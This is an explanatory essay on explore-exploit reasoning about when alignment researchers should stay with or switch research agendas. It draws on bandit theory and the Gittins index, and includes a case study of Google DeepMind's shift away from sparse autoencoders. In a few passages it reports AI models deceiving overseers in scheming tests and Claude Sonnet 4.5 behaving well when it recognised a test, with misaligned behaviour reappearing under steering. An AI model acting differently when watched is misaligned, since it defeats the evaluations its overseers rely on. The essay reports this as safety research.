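# How Fast Should Alignment Research Agendas Turn Over? Explore-Exploit Reasoning About Switching and Persistence

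## Research agendas as choices under uncertainty

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is part of technical AI safety, which also covers ways to contain systems that pursue something else. Researchers disagree about which problems matter most and which methods could solve them, and many of the systems they worry about do not exist yet. They therefore choose a line of work without knowing its value, and a year later they face the choice of whether to continue or switch. Decision theorists call this an explore-exploit problem, where exploring means choosing an option for what it will teach and exploiting means choosing the one that looks best now. Funders face the same choice about the research they support.

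### What counts as an agenda

A research agenda is a line of work whose members share a problem, a method and an account of how success would help. Alignment researchers call that account a theory of change, and it often distinguishes agendas that otherwise look alike. For example, two groups can probe the same model with the same tools, one to catch it lying while it runs and the other to learn how it computes. If the tools turn out to be useless for catching lies, only the first group has a reason to stop.

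One alignment research agenda is to reverse-engineer neural networks. Training sets the billions of numbers that determine a network's behaviour, but nobody can tell from those numbers why the network behaves as it does. Researchers break a trained network into parts, describe what small groups of parts ("circuits") compute, and check each description by altering the parts and seeing whether the behaviour changes as predicted. If they succeed, developers could foresee how a model will act in untested situations.

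Agent foundations researchers look for mathematical definitions of concepts such as agency, optimisation and abstraction, and try to prove what any aligned system would have to be like, including what is impossible. They hope that someone can later use the theorems to design systems that stay safe even while modifying themselves. They may have no experiment to run for years.

Another agenda is testing models for misbehaviour. Researchers put a current model in a scenario where it could gain by deceiving its overseers, and record whether it does so. They aim to find scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal the developers did not intend, before it does harm. This work can produce results quickly, but critics argue that the scenarios are contrived and that the researchers read too much human motive into the models.

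All three agendas appear in the 2025 survey by Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews the field every year. Its compilers also guess how hard a version of the alignment problem each agenda could handle. They label reverse-engineering and agent foundations "worst-case", meaning the work should still help if powerful systems commonly seek power and hide it well. They give tests for scheming a milder label, "pessimistic". An agenda's value therefore depends partly on how hard alignment is, which nobody has settled.

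The boundaries of a research agenda are fuzzy. Arb Research treats an agenda as something that spans many papers and organisations, and suggests that similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators" might hold one together. Some agendas have clear leadership and a plan, while others are enormous and have no leader. One example of the latter is "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a trained model by optimising its outputs, as the post-training teams at most AI companies do.

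### Turnover, and what people mean by switching

Turnover is the share of a field's effort that moves from one agenda to another in a given period. If N researchers work in the field and fᵢⱼ of them were on agenda i last year and are on agenda j this year, turnover is the sum of fᵢⱼ over all i ≠ j, divided by N. Turnover does not measure how much the field's mix of effort has changed. That change is half the sum of the absolute changes in each agenda's share.

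Imagine 100 researchers, with 50 on agenda A, 30 on B and 20 on C.

| What happens during the year | Turnover | Change in the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people go from A to B, ten from B to C, ten from C to A | 30% | 0 points |
| Ten people go from A to B and nobody else moves | 10% | 10 points |
| Nobody moves, and 25 newcomers join A | 0% | 10 points |

If the population of researchers is fixed, the change in the mix of agendas can't exceed turnover, because each researcher who switches shifts the shares by at most one person's worth and opposite switches cancel out. Newcomers remove this limit, since they can change the mix even if no existing researcher switches. This matters because the field grows by around 20% a year, by Arb Research's estimate.

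So a complaint that "people switch too fast" might be about individuals losing skills and leaving work half-finished, or about the mix of agendas, with some losing all their researchers. The rotation in the table's top row doesn't leave any agenda short of staff, but it does leave every agenda with more beginners.

Teams also make turnover harder to measure. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), the previous edition of the Arb Research survey, lists Cadenza, a group of three that used to work on interpreting the concepts inside models and now builds detectors for dishonesty. A headcount would show three switches, but the group may have made only one decision. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for years the best-known home of agent foundations, became a policy organisation, and the definition of turnover misses this exit from technical research. A team can end while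 its agenda continues. OpenAI's Superalignment team, set up to build an automated alignment researcher, closed in 2024, but that year's review still listed 10 to 50 people working on the agenda.

### The bandit problem

The standard model of repeated choice under uncertainty is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces a row of machines, each with its own unknown payout rate, and wants the largest total payoff. Each pull brings some payoff and some information about that machine only. Always choosing the machine with the best record so far risks settling on a mediocre one after an early lucky streak, and trying every machine forever wastes pulls on ones that are clearly bad.

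| Bandit problem | Alignment research | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | One research agenda | Agendas overlap, split and merge |
| One pull | One period of work, say a year of one researcher's time | Some agendas need several years before a "pull" returns anything |
| Reward | Progress towards AI systems that pursue what people intend | Nobody observes this directly; papers and test scores stand in for it |
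| Belief | The probability a researcher gives to the agenda's being sound | Evidence about one agenda can bear on others |
| Horizon | The time left in which results could still matter | It depends on AI timelines, that is, beliefs about how soon very powerful AI will arrive |
| Player | A researcher, a team, a funder or the whole field | These players want different things and act at the same time |

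The row on belief matters most from year to year. Suppose a researcher's prior, or starting belief, is that an agenda has a 20% chance of being sound. She thinks a sound agenda would produce a clear result within a year 60% of the time, and that an unsound one would do so 10% of the time, by luck. If a clear result arrives, her probability rises by Bayes's rule to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08), or 60%. If none does, it falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.72), or 10%. This updated figure, her posterior, becomes the prior for the next year. Whether 10% is low enough to justify leaving depends on her alternatives, the years remaining and what she would lose by moving. The simplest version of the problem has an exact solution, the Gittins index, which gives each arm a score computed from that arm alone.

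Long before alignment was a field of any size, David Hogg (2009), in *Is cosmology just a plausibility argument?*, compared a scientist choosing what to work on each morning to a gambler choosing a lever. The scientist could make incremental improvements to the orthodox model of the universe or develop a radical alternative. Hogg offered this as an analogy, without data, but the consequence he drew applies well beyond cosmology: the right choice depends on the player's circumstances as well as on the levers. Younger scientists need a doctorate, then a job, then tenure, so on his account they should tolerate less risk and discount distant payoffs more heavily than older scientists. Two people with identical beliefs about an agenda could then reasonably differ on whether to stay on it.

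Hogg also said the model is too simple. In a footnote, he wrote that the levers' payoffs change as the surrounding science changes, and that new levers appear. This happens often in alignment. For example, researchers recently found that training a language model on one narrow antisocial task can make it misbehave broadly. Arb Research lists the study of that effect, which was not possible a few years earlier, as a new agenda that quickly produced a stream of work.

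He also noted in a footnote, which I think deserves more weight, that a scientist has far more options than chances to try them. The 2025 survey sorts the field into about 70 agendas. A researcher who gave each one a single year would need about 70 years, so individuals can't try everything before settling and have to judge most agendas on their priors and other people's results. The field as a whole can cover them all.

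Unlike the arms in the textbook problem, research agendas are not independent, because the value of many of them depends on how hard alignment is. A researcher can therefore learn a good deal about an agenda she has never worked on. For example, convincing evidence that models hide their intentions well would raise the expected value of every worst-case agenda and lower that of several others, whoever found it.

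### What records of turnover exist

Nobody keeps a register of who works on which agenda, but there are some partial sources. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* gives rough headcounts for some groups, including a team of four to six that started in spring 2022. *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed* collects answers from people at Constellation, a Bay Area hub for AI safety work, on what had changed since September 2023. The Shallow review series, published in 2023, 2024 and 2025, comes closest to a census.

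Comparing the three editions is an unreliable way to count how often researchers switch agendas, because the categories change as well as the people. Proposals to let an AI act only when it can supply a proof or strong assurance of safety were listed under "Theory" in 2023, under "Control the thing" in 2024, and in 2025 in a separate group for approaches that seek assurances about a system's outputs. Max Tegmark, Steve Omohundro and David "davidad" Dalrymple are among the names listed all three times. A count of moves between top-level headings would record two switches for each of them, even though they had stayed with the same kind of proposal.

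The sharpest break is between 2024 and 2025. Arb Research replaced the old split between controlling and understanding models with one between "black-box" work, on behaviour, and "white-box" work, on internals. It also split some agendas, merged others, and sorted less by prominent people and more by type of solution. Testing, previously a branch of "Understand existing models", became a top-level category, and *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), the website version, lists 34 papers under capability tests alone. Interpretability gained an entry for "pragmatic" work, which uses lightweight tools on concrete safety problems and gives up on complete reverse-engineering. This new entry reflects a real change in research, since Google DeepMind's interpretability team made the same pivot, but we can't tell from the label how large the change was.

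An unchanged label can also hide a change in researchers' methods. The 2024 edition keeps an entry for the descendants of shard theory, a theory of how an agent's values form from many competing influences, but notes that the agenda is now more about empirical machine learning.

The counts and estimates are no steadier. The series had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. If links had grown with the field, at 20% a year, the 2025 figure would have been about 360, and the compilers say they looked harder. Estimated staff on iterative alignment went from "1000+" in 2024 to "more than 500" in 2025. It is very unlikely that half of them left, since both figures are rough guesses and the group has no clear boundary.

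This record is biased in a way that matters for the dispute about switching. It can make a theorist who spends eighteen months on a hard problem without publishing look much like one who quit. Each edition covers roughly a year, and the 2025 compilers moved agendas with no public output in that year to the bottom of the list and inactive ones to a "Graveyard", though they first checked with people on most of these agendas. They also acknowledge that they mostly capture work that is already far enough along to write a paper about.

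The reviews are therefore good evidence that particular agendas appeared, grew or went quiet, but poor evidence for any percentage turnover rate. Calculating a usable one would require a fixed list of people and a fixed list of agendas, with the same labels applied to both years. The data needed may exist, because the 2025 edition gathered all the papers of about 120 AI safety researchers and its compilers published their data and code.

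### Two views of the right rate

One reason to switch agendas quickly is that nobody knows which are sound, so researchers can learn more from a few months on an untried agenda than from another year on a familiar one. The models under study also change so quickly that last year's best project may be out of date. And if very powerful AI arrives within a few years, an agenda that needs ten will not be finished in time to help. AE Studio, a consultancy with its own alignment team, roughly follows this reasoning, trying many quick, high-variance ideas that could produce results even on short timelines.

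The opposing argument is that some of the most valuable work produces no results for years, so a field that drops work after its first year without results will never learn what it was worth. Hogg reports that Blandford made a version of this complaint about cosmology in the 1990s, saying that when young researchers ignore unlikely ideas, nobody properly tests them or rules them out. Blandford also urged Hogg to stop gathering data and go away for a long period of concentration, as Darwin did on the *Beagle*.

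Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret a year without results. The researcher in the example above halved her confidence after one such year because she expected a sound agenda to have a 60% chance of showing something in that time. If she had expected a 12% chance, as she might for a hard piece of theory, the same year would have lowered her confidence only from 20% to 19.6%. She would need many such years to learn much, and advocates of fast switching doubt that she has that much time.

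## The basic rule for staying or switching

If every year on an agenda ended in clear success or failure, and researchers could switch agendas without losing anything, there would be an exact rule for when to leave. Alignment research doesn't meet these conditions, and many arguments about turnover are about how far it departs from them.

### The Gittins index

A researcher might have to choose between two agendas. One has a known chance of producing a clear result in any one year, and the other has an unknown chance. She can stay on the known agenda forever, or start on the unknown one and move to the known one whenever she likes. If the known chance is high, she should stay with the known agenda. If it is low, she should try the unknown one. The Gittins index of the unknown agenda is the known chance at which she would be indifferent between these two options. Scully and Terenin (2025),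 in *The Gittins Index*, describe this as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, write the index as a ratio:

G = max over τ of E[Σ βᵗrₜ] / E[Σ βᵗ], where both sums run from t = 0 to τ − 1

Here rₜ is the reward in year t, β is the discount factor, E is the expected value, and τ is a plan for when to leave, which can depend only on the results so far. The numerator is the reward she expects to collect before leaving. The denominator is the time she expects to spend, with later years counting for less. The index is the best average yearly reward that any plan for leaving can achieve. The optimal policy is to work each year on the agenda with the highest index, then recalculate that agenda's index using the result.

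Scully and Terenin retell an anecdote about an expert who, when asked how he would react to news of a solution, replied that the bandit problem "is not of such a nature that it can be solved". His pessimism was reasonable, because the problem grows exponentially with the number of arms. If each of the 70 or so agendas in Arb Research's 2025 survey could be in just ten states of knowledge, a planner who considered them jointly would face 10⁷⁰ combinations. The index lets her solve 70 small problems instead.

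### Why an untried agenda scores above its average

Suppose the researcher knows nothing about a new agenda, so she treats every yearly chance of success from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). Her expected chance of success is 50%, but the index is higher than 0.5 because she can leave the agenda if it goes badly.

One plan is to stay until the first failure. She will probably leave a bad agenda almost at once but may stay with a good one for years, so good agendas take up most of her time. With a discount factor of 0.9, she expects 1.73 successes in 2.56 years, both discounted, or about 0.68 a year. A slightly more tolerant plan does better. *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials* (Katehakis and Derman, 1985) calculates the index for doctors choosing between treatments, and its figure for an untried treatment comes to 0.70. The paper tabulates lifetime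 totals, so the figures below are its entries multiplied by 1 − β to give a yearly rate.

| Record so far | Expected chance of success | Index, β = 0.5 | Index, β = 0.75 | Index, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untried | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| One failure | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Two failures | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Three failures | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Four failures | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

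The index rises from left to right because discoveries are worth more to a patient researcher. Katehakis and Derman interpret 1 − β as the chance, in each period, that the whole experiment ends. A discount factor of 0.5 then means two years of work on average, and 0.9 means ten. Finding out whether an agenda is good lowers output for about the same time in both cases, perhaps a year or two, but a researcher with ten years has longer to use a good one.

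At a discount factor of 0.99, the plan of leaving at the first failure gives 0.79, so the index must be at least that high. The index approaches 1 as the discount factor does. More generally, *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019) proves that, for a sufficiently patient player, the index measures the highest average reward still plausible on the evidence.

The index's bonus for uncertainty shrinks as evidence arrives. An agenda with nine successes and nine failures also has an expected 50% chance of success, but at a discount factor of 0.9 its index is only 0.54. An agenda that has produced clear results in three years out of five has an index of 0.66, which is still lower than that of an untried agenda.

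This is a good theoretical argument for fast switching, but it depends heavily on the uniform prior, under which half of all new agendas would succeed in most years. A researcher who thinks new agendas usually fail should start them lower. If her prior is as pessimistic as a uniform prior updated on three failures, she expects a 20% chance of success and the new agenda starts at 0.30 instead of 0.70.

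### A familiar agenda against an untried one

Suppose a researcher knows from long experience that her current agenda gives a clear result in 60% of years. A new agenda appears, and she has a uniform prior over its yearly chance of giving a clear result. Her discount factor is 0.9.

She should try the new agenda because its index of 0.70 is higher than her current agenda's 0.60, even though she expects the new one to do worse next year. If the first year fails, the new agenda's index drops to 0.50 and she should return to the old one for good, because an agenda's index doesn't change while she isn't working on it.

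If the first year succeeds, the index rises to 0.80. A failure in the second year lowers it to 0.63, which is still high enough for her to stay. Another failure in the third year lowers it to 0.52, so she should return to her old agenda.

How many failures she should accept depends on how often her familiar agenda works. If it works in 45% of years, she should leave the new one after two straight failures, and after three if it works in 35%. Her patience also matters. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a familiar agenda that works in 60% of years, she shouldn't try the new one at all.

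The gain from exploring in this example is small. She can expect a total of 6.0 discounted successes if she never leaves her familiar agenda, and about 6.2 if she tries the new one and leaves it at the first failure.

She will also abandon some good agendas by mistake. The new agenda has a 40% chance of being better than the old one, but a fifth of these better agendas will fail in their first year, and she will then drop them permanently. This policy is still optimal for one person, but if everyone in a field follows it, the whole field could lose the same sound ideas.

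### High upside and high averages

The index also applies when each option reveals its whole value at once. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes a searcher with several closed boxes. She pays a fee to open each one, may have to wait for the result, and in the end keeps only the best prize she has found.

His example is a firm looking for a cheaper way to make a product. It can develop two technologies, but will use only one.

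| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Research cost | 15 | 20 |
| Time needed | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise nothing |
| Expected value if developed alone, at 10% interest | 55.5 | 19.7 |

The firm should develop omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, faster and safer and has a higher average payoff. Starting with omega and turning to alpha only if omega fails has an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha and turning to omega only if alpha yields 55.

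Weitzman gives each box a "reservation price", the guaranteed prize that would make the searcher indifferent between taking it and opening the box. His formula gives about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha. She should open boxes in descending order of reservation price, and stop when the best prize so far is worth more than the reservation price of every box still closed. The severity of the bad outcomes doesn't affect the order, because after a disappointment she can open another box. A small chance of a very large prize raises the reservation price a lot, since it could end the search early.

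Research funders can choose badly if they always pick the project they expect to add most to the best result so far. Scully and Terenin give an example. A searcher already has a prize of 10 and can open two more boxes at a cost of 1 each. The first box contains 14 half the time and the second contains 18 a fifth of the time; otherwise they are empty. If she could open only one, the first would add more after costs, 1.0 against 0.6. But she can open both, and she does better by starting with the second, with an expected total after costs of 11.4 against 11.3. The difference is small here but can be arbitrarily large in other cases.

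Weitzman's result supports trying long shots early if there is time to try something else afterwards. If the firm can develop only one technology, the safer one, alpha, is the better choice by a wide margin. A person could therefore be right to encourage a field to work on long shots while avoiding them in her own career. Weitzman left out the option of abandoning a project halfway, which is the choice researchers face most often.

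### When the alternative is another search

In the worked example, the researcher could always return to a familiar agenda. In *When to Abandon a Research Project and Search for a New One*, McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler (2018) asked how long a firm should persist with an uncertain project if its only alternative is to look for another. The firm can't tell how close the project is to completion.

*When to Abandon an Unresolved Project*, a summary for general readers by the same three economists in INSEAD Knowledge, reports that the best time to give up hardly depends on a project's probability of success, as long as that probability is below about 50%. It depends mainly on how quickly the firm finds new projects and how quickly successful projects usually come through. A firm that finds new projects faster should give up sooner.

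This is counterintuitive, because one would expect a long shot to deserve less patience. But if most projects are long shots, the next one will be a long shot too. A simplified calculation, which counts successes per year and ignores discounting, shows how this works. Let p be the chance that a project is sound, λ the yearly rate at which sound projects succeed, S the average time it takes to find a new project, and T the time after which the firm gives up. The best T satisfies

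e^(λT) = 1 + λT + λS / (1 − p)

The probability of success appears only in the term 1 − p, which barely changes when p is small. If sound projects take two years on average and finding a new one takes six months, the firm should give up after about 1.3 years when one project in ten is sound, and after about 1.5 years when three in ten are. If finding a new project takes two years and one in ten is sound, the firm should give up after about 2.4 years.

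For an alignment researcher, "this agenda probably won't work" is a weak reason to leave by itself, since she could say the same of most agendas. She also needs to know how long a sound agenda of this kind takes to show results, and how soon she could find another that is equally promising. The time to results is hard to estimate in a field with few completed successes. If she guesses one year when the true figure is five, she will leave far too early.

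### When only the final choice counts

The Gittins index counts results obtained during the search as well as after it. But a field may need one working method by a certain date, with earlier results mattering only as evidence. Computer scientists call this problem pure exploration. *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation* (Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv, 2024) summarises a version that Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz studied in 2011. The player tests the arms and then recommends one. Her only loss is the difference between the best arm's average payoff and that of the arm she recommends.

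A researcher following the Gittins index drops a promising agenda after an unlucky year because another year on it would reduce her output. Under pure exploration, however, that output has no value, so she should keep testing any agenda that could still turn out to be best.

She should also avoid choosing too early. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (Burtini, Loeppky and Lawrence, 2015) describes a gambler who pulls each of two machines five times and then plays whichever paid out more often forever. If the machines pay out 50% and 40% of the time, and the gambler breaks ties with a coin toss, she will pick the worse one about 38% of the time.

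Pure exploration is a good but imperfect fit for a field that expects to need a reliable alignment method before very powerful AI arrives. AI companies already release models, so partial progress has some value now. Alignment methods also improve as people work on them, unlike slot machines, whose payout rates are fixed. A field that tested 70 agendas evenly until the deadline might know which was best and still not have a usable method.

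Lizzeri and colleagues analyse a situation in between, where a decision-maker uses one project while studying another, much as a company might train its models with one alignment method while its researchers investigate alternatives. The decision-maker doesn't see the payoffs of the project she uses, and learns only from conclusive news about the project she is studying.

When good news tends to arrive faster than bad news, the best plan is highly persistent. If no news comes, the researcher changes the project she is studying at most once. In the classical bandit problem, she would instead end up alternating between the two projects until news arrived, and might then settle permanently on the worse one.

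This is because information is useful only if it could change what she does. If studying an alternative turns up nothing, she becomes more pessimistic about it, but she wasn't using it anyway, so she has no reason to change what she uses or what she studies. This is one of the better theoretical arguments for staying with an agenda through years without results. It doesn't require special optimism about the agenda, but it assumes that someone else is already using the best available method.

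### How people choose in experiments

People don't naturally follow the optimal policy, even in simple laboratory versions of the problem. In *A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation*, Ding, Feng and Rong (2022) had university students choose between two options for 100 or 200 rounds. The options paid out in 50% and 40% of rounds for some students, and in 60% and 40% for others. The students knew that the payout rates were fixed but not what they were. They earned money for each point and could see their complete history.

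They explored too much. With experience, they became less likely to choose the option with the worse record, but more slowly than they should have. Ding and colleagues attribute this partly to risk aversion and partly to random error.

They also found mathematically that, over very long games, players who explore somewhat too much lose a bit more than necessary, but those who explore too little do far worse because they can get stuck on the wrong option. In games of realistic length, the best amount of exploration is lower because there is less time left to use what players learn.

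The students' choices don't show that alignment researchers switch too often. The students saw a result within seconds and made at least 100 choices, while a researcher might make a dozen in a career. They could change options with one click and lost nothing by it. Nobody judged them on persistence or hired them for their expertise in one option. Any of these differences could make researchers explore less than the students did, though slower feedback could also make them explore more.

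*Learning When to Quit* (2025), an economics paper, studies a case closer to real research. It estimates how quickly authors learn whether their projects will become technology standards. But those authors eventually find out whether they succeeded, and alignment researchers get no comparable verdict.

### What the rule requires

Chakravorty and Mahajan list the features of the bandit problem that make the index optimal: the player works on one arm at a time, the other arms don't change while she does, and her reward depends only on the arm she is working on. The standard problem also has constant discounting and no penalty for switching, and research meets none of these conditions.

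| Condition | How research breaks it |
|---|---|
| Each period's work brings an informative reward | Results often arrive late and are only indirect signs of progress |
| The discount factor is constant | A researcher who expects very powerful AI by a certain date has less time left every year |
| Switching is free | She loses skills, momentum and half-finished work |
| Arms stay as they are when left alone | Other people's results and new AI models change an agenda's prospects while she works elsewhere |
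| There is one player | Many researchers and funders choose at once and can learn from each other |

The arms must also be independent, and alignment agendas aren't. Weitzman thought it plausible that a searcher should favour a box whose contents reveal something about the others, but he found no simple rule for doing so except in elementary cases.

The index can be useful even when its conditions don't hold. Scully and Terenin report that it performs very well in some problems where it isn't optimal, such as choosing which expensive experiment to run next and scheduling jobs in a queue. In both problems, however, the decision-maker soon sees the outcome of each step.

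## Switching when feedback is scarce, slow or indirect

Alignment researchers often work without the informative yearly reward that the Gittins index assumes. Their feedback can be rare, with a sound agenda producing a clear result only once in many years and at no predictable time. It can be delayed until a long project ends. It can also be indirect, when a researcher gets quick results on a measurable proxy for the goal she cares about. People complain of "poor feedback loops" in all three cases, but a year without progress means something different in each.

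### Rare signals

Suppose a researcher gives an agenda a 30% chance of being sound. If it is sound, it produces a clear result in a fraction h of years, at random. If it is unsound, it never does. After n years without a result, Bayes's rule puts the chance that it is sound at

P = 0.3(1 − h)ⁿ / [0.3(1 − h)ⁿ + 0.7]

| Silent years | Result every 2 years (h = 0.5) | Result every 5 years (h = 0.2) | Result every 20 years (h = 0.05) |
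|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 18% | 26% | 29% |
| 2 | 10% | 22% | 28% |
| 5 | 1% | 12% | 25% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 4% | 20% |

Two years without a result is strong evidence against an agenda that should produce one every two years, but almost none against an agenda that should produce one every twenty.

To decide whether to leave, she also needs V, the value of the result, and w, the value of a year on her best alternative. Assume that the result is a one-off prize and that she would move to the alternative after winning it. Another year on the agenda is then worth P × h × V, and she should stay as long as

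P × h × V > w

She doesn't need to look more than one year ahead. P can only fall while she hears nothing, so if another year of work isn't worthwhile now, no later year will be.

Suppose the prize is worth 20 years of work on the alternative. If the agenda should give a result every other year, she should leave after two years without one, because a third year would be worth slightly less than a year on the alternative. If it should give a result every twenty years, she shouldn't start, because even the first year is worth only 0.3 of a year on the alternative. If the prize is worth 100 years of work on the alternative, she should start either agenda, and leave the fast one after five years without a result and the slow one after eleven.

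A slow agenda is worth starting only if success would be very valuable, but a researcher who was right to start one should not be easily discouraged. The theoretical programme of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a bet of this kind.

In practice she doesn't know h. Suppose she thinks a sound agenda is equally likely to be fast (h = 0.5) or slow (h = 0.05), and the prize is again worth 100 years. After five silent years she should still give the agenda a 15% chance of being sound, though if it is sound it is almost certainly slow. She should leave anyway, because another year on it is now worth slightly less than a year on the alternative.

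She would then be abandoning an agenda that has a one-in-seven chance of being right. This is sensible for her, but she shouldn't tell other people that the agenda failed, and a funder shouldn't treat her departure as a refutation. The agenda's defenders also gain little by saying that it is merely slow, because slowness would explain the lack of results without lowering P as much, but it would also mean a lower h, and the decision depends on their product.

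### Delayed signals

Now suppose the researcher is on a four-year project that will produce a clear result at the end and no evidence before then. She again starts by giving it a 30% chance of working. She will see no evidence in the first three years whether or not it works, so P stays at 30%.

Her reasons for staying get stronger over time. If the prize is worth 15 years of the alternative, she should start, since she expects 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 years' worth of value for four years of work. After three years without feedback, she expects the same 4.5 years' worth for one more year of work. The years she has already spent matter only because they have shortened the wait, so this isn't the sunk cost fallacy.

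If her manager treated the project as a rare-signal agenda with h = 0.5, he would put its chances at 10% after two years. He would then expect two more years of work to produce 1.5 years' worth of value, so he would cancel a good project halfway through.

A milestone can shorten the delay. Suppose 90% of the projects that will eventually work pass some intermediate test by the end of the first year, and 40% of the others do. If her project misses the test, its chance of working falls from 30% to about 7%, and she can leave three years early. But those two percentages are hard to know, and if projects that work often miss the test, missing it is a poor reason for her to quit.

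### Signals about a stand-in

Researchers who can't observe progress on the real goal often use a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for that goal. Proxy tasks can produce results within days. How much a researcher should learn from a result depends on how much more often useful methods succeed at the task than useless ones.

Suppose a researcher thinks a method has a 30% chance of helping with the real goal. If helpful methods pass the proxy test 80% of the time and unhelpful ones 10% of the time, a pass should raise her estimate to 77%. If unhelpful methods pass 60% of the time, a pass should raise her estimate only to 36%.

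Ten passes on independent tests of the weaker kind would raise her estimate to 88%. But if all ten tests share a flaw that lets the same useless methods through, ten passes are hardly stronger evidence than one. A researcher can therefore get frequent, precise numbers and still learn almost nothing about her agenda.

### Google DeepMind's pivot

Interpretability researchers argued publicly about this for a long time. Mechanistic interpretability studies how neural networks work internally, and its most ambitious form is the reverse-engineering agenda described earlier. In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. According to its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team now starts from a "North Star", a goal that would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, and looks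 for a proxy task that tracks progress toward it.

The team considers a proxy task good if success on it would make you believe you had moved towards the North Star. The example above applies this test by comparing 80% with 10% or 60%.

Its main illustration comes from Anthropic, whose usual tests for misaligned behaviour found a rate of 0% in Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading text, on two contrasting prompts, one of which suggested a test. When they subtracted the difference while the model ran, a technique called steering, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. The North Star is to stop future models from acting differently under test, and Sonnet 4.5 was among the best stand-ins for those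 models at the time.

The pragmatic team still allows projects that begin from curiosity, but with a time limit. A researcher picks a setting likely to contain something interesting and sets a deadline in advance, which the team aims to keep to two weeks. At the deadline she looks for a proxy task that could confirm what she has found, ideally with advice from someone outside the project. If she can't find one, she should move on or extend the deadline at most once. Speaking in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* the day after the post came out, Nanda explained that most research directions are unfruitful, so a researcher needs something that helps her "fail fast".

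This recommendation is mostly about changing approaches quickly, rather than agendas. The team is happy for a researcher to keep the same hard problem and try a new approach every two weeks, so she could change approach twenty times in a year without changing agendas. The team itself moved much more slowly, spending most of 2024 on one technique before leaving it.

### The sparse autoencoder case

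That technique was the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. A language model's activations are hard to read because each number helps represent many concepts. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each entry would match a recognisable concept, which would have made reverse-engineering much easier.

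In early 2024 the team judged its SAEs mainly by how well they reconstructed activations while using few dictionary entries. It had plenty of measurements and its scores improved, but Nanda says he didn't learn much in the first half of that year. Nobody could say how low the reconstruction error had to be for an SAE to be useful, or what a smaller but still substantial error meant.

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* points out that the common measures were also easy to misread. Researchers replace a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts text, measured by its "loss". They often report "loss recovered", which is how much of the increase in loss caused by deleting the activations is avoided by using the reconstruction instead. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, rises to 12 when researchers delete the activations, and is 2.5 with the SAE's reconstruction.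 The SAE has recovered 95% of the loss, but a rise of 0.5 is a serious setback when the loss is that low, and an SAE that missed half or even most of the model's concepts might cause no larger a rise.

The team then tried using SAEs for particular tasks. In a 2025 progress update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training data. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the activations, and the researchers decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

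Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAEs in conditions where they ought to have an advantage, such as scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data, and also used them to spot misleading patterns and poor-quality datasets. Simple methods did about as well or better. Their companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, calls the results "substantially more negative" than those they had published a few months earlier. It warns that reconstruction loss, which newer SAE designs had kept improving, may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

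SAEs did better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. For example, they helped show that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. The Google DeepMind team concluded that SAEs are useful for generating hypotheses but usually worse than simple methods for detecting or changing a concept that a researcher has already chosen. The team mentions one partial exception, a study in which SAEs seemed better at finding personal information in text, though not when the text was only in English.

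The team got frequent feedback, but on the wrong proxy. During the months when it learned least, it had a precise number it could improve every week. The team benefited from asking a question whose answer could change its plans.

The team's reason for leaving also fits the rule for staying or switching. It thought SAEs weren't useful enough to justify the amount of work the field was putting into them, which is a comparison between P × h × V and w. It didn't conclude that SAEs were useless or that its original hope was false.

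### What the team claims

Google DeepMind lists the premises it thinks its approach depends on. The team wants to help AGI go well and wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It thinks AGI is likely enough to arrive in two to five years that it gives extra weight to work that would help in that case. But it would want tight feedback even if AGI were twenty years away, because it thinks long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps and researchers with feedback make more progress for the same effort. It is sceptical of long-term bets with no clear milestones.

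The team calls reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't ask anyone to stop it. It accepts that undirected basic science might produce the most important breakthroughs, and that aggressive time limits might prevent some of them. Members disagree about how much of that work to do. They recommend that the marginal researcher, meaning the next person choosing what to work on, be more pragmatic than the field currently is.

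They do insist that people should judge reverse-engineering, like everything else, by its results on tasks. This is the most contentious part of the post, because defenders of reverse-engineering think its main benefits will come after researchers understand much more than they do now.

### Replies from the ambitious side

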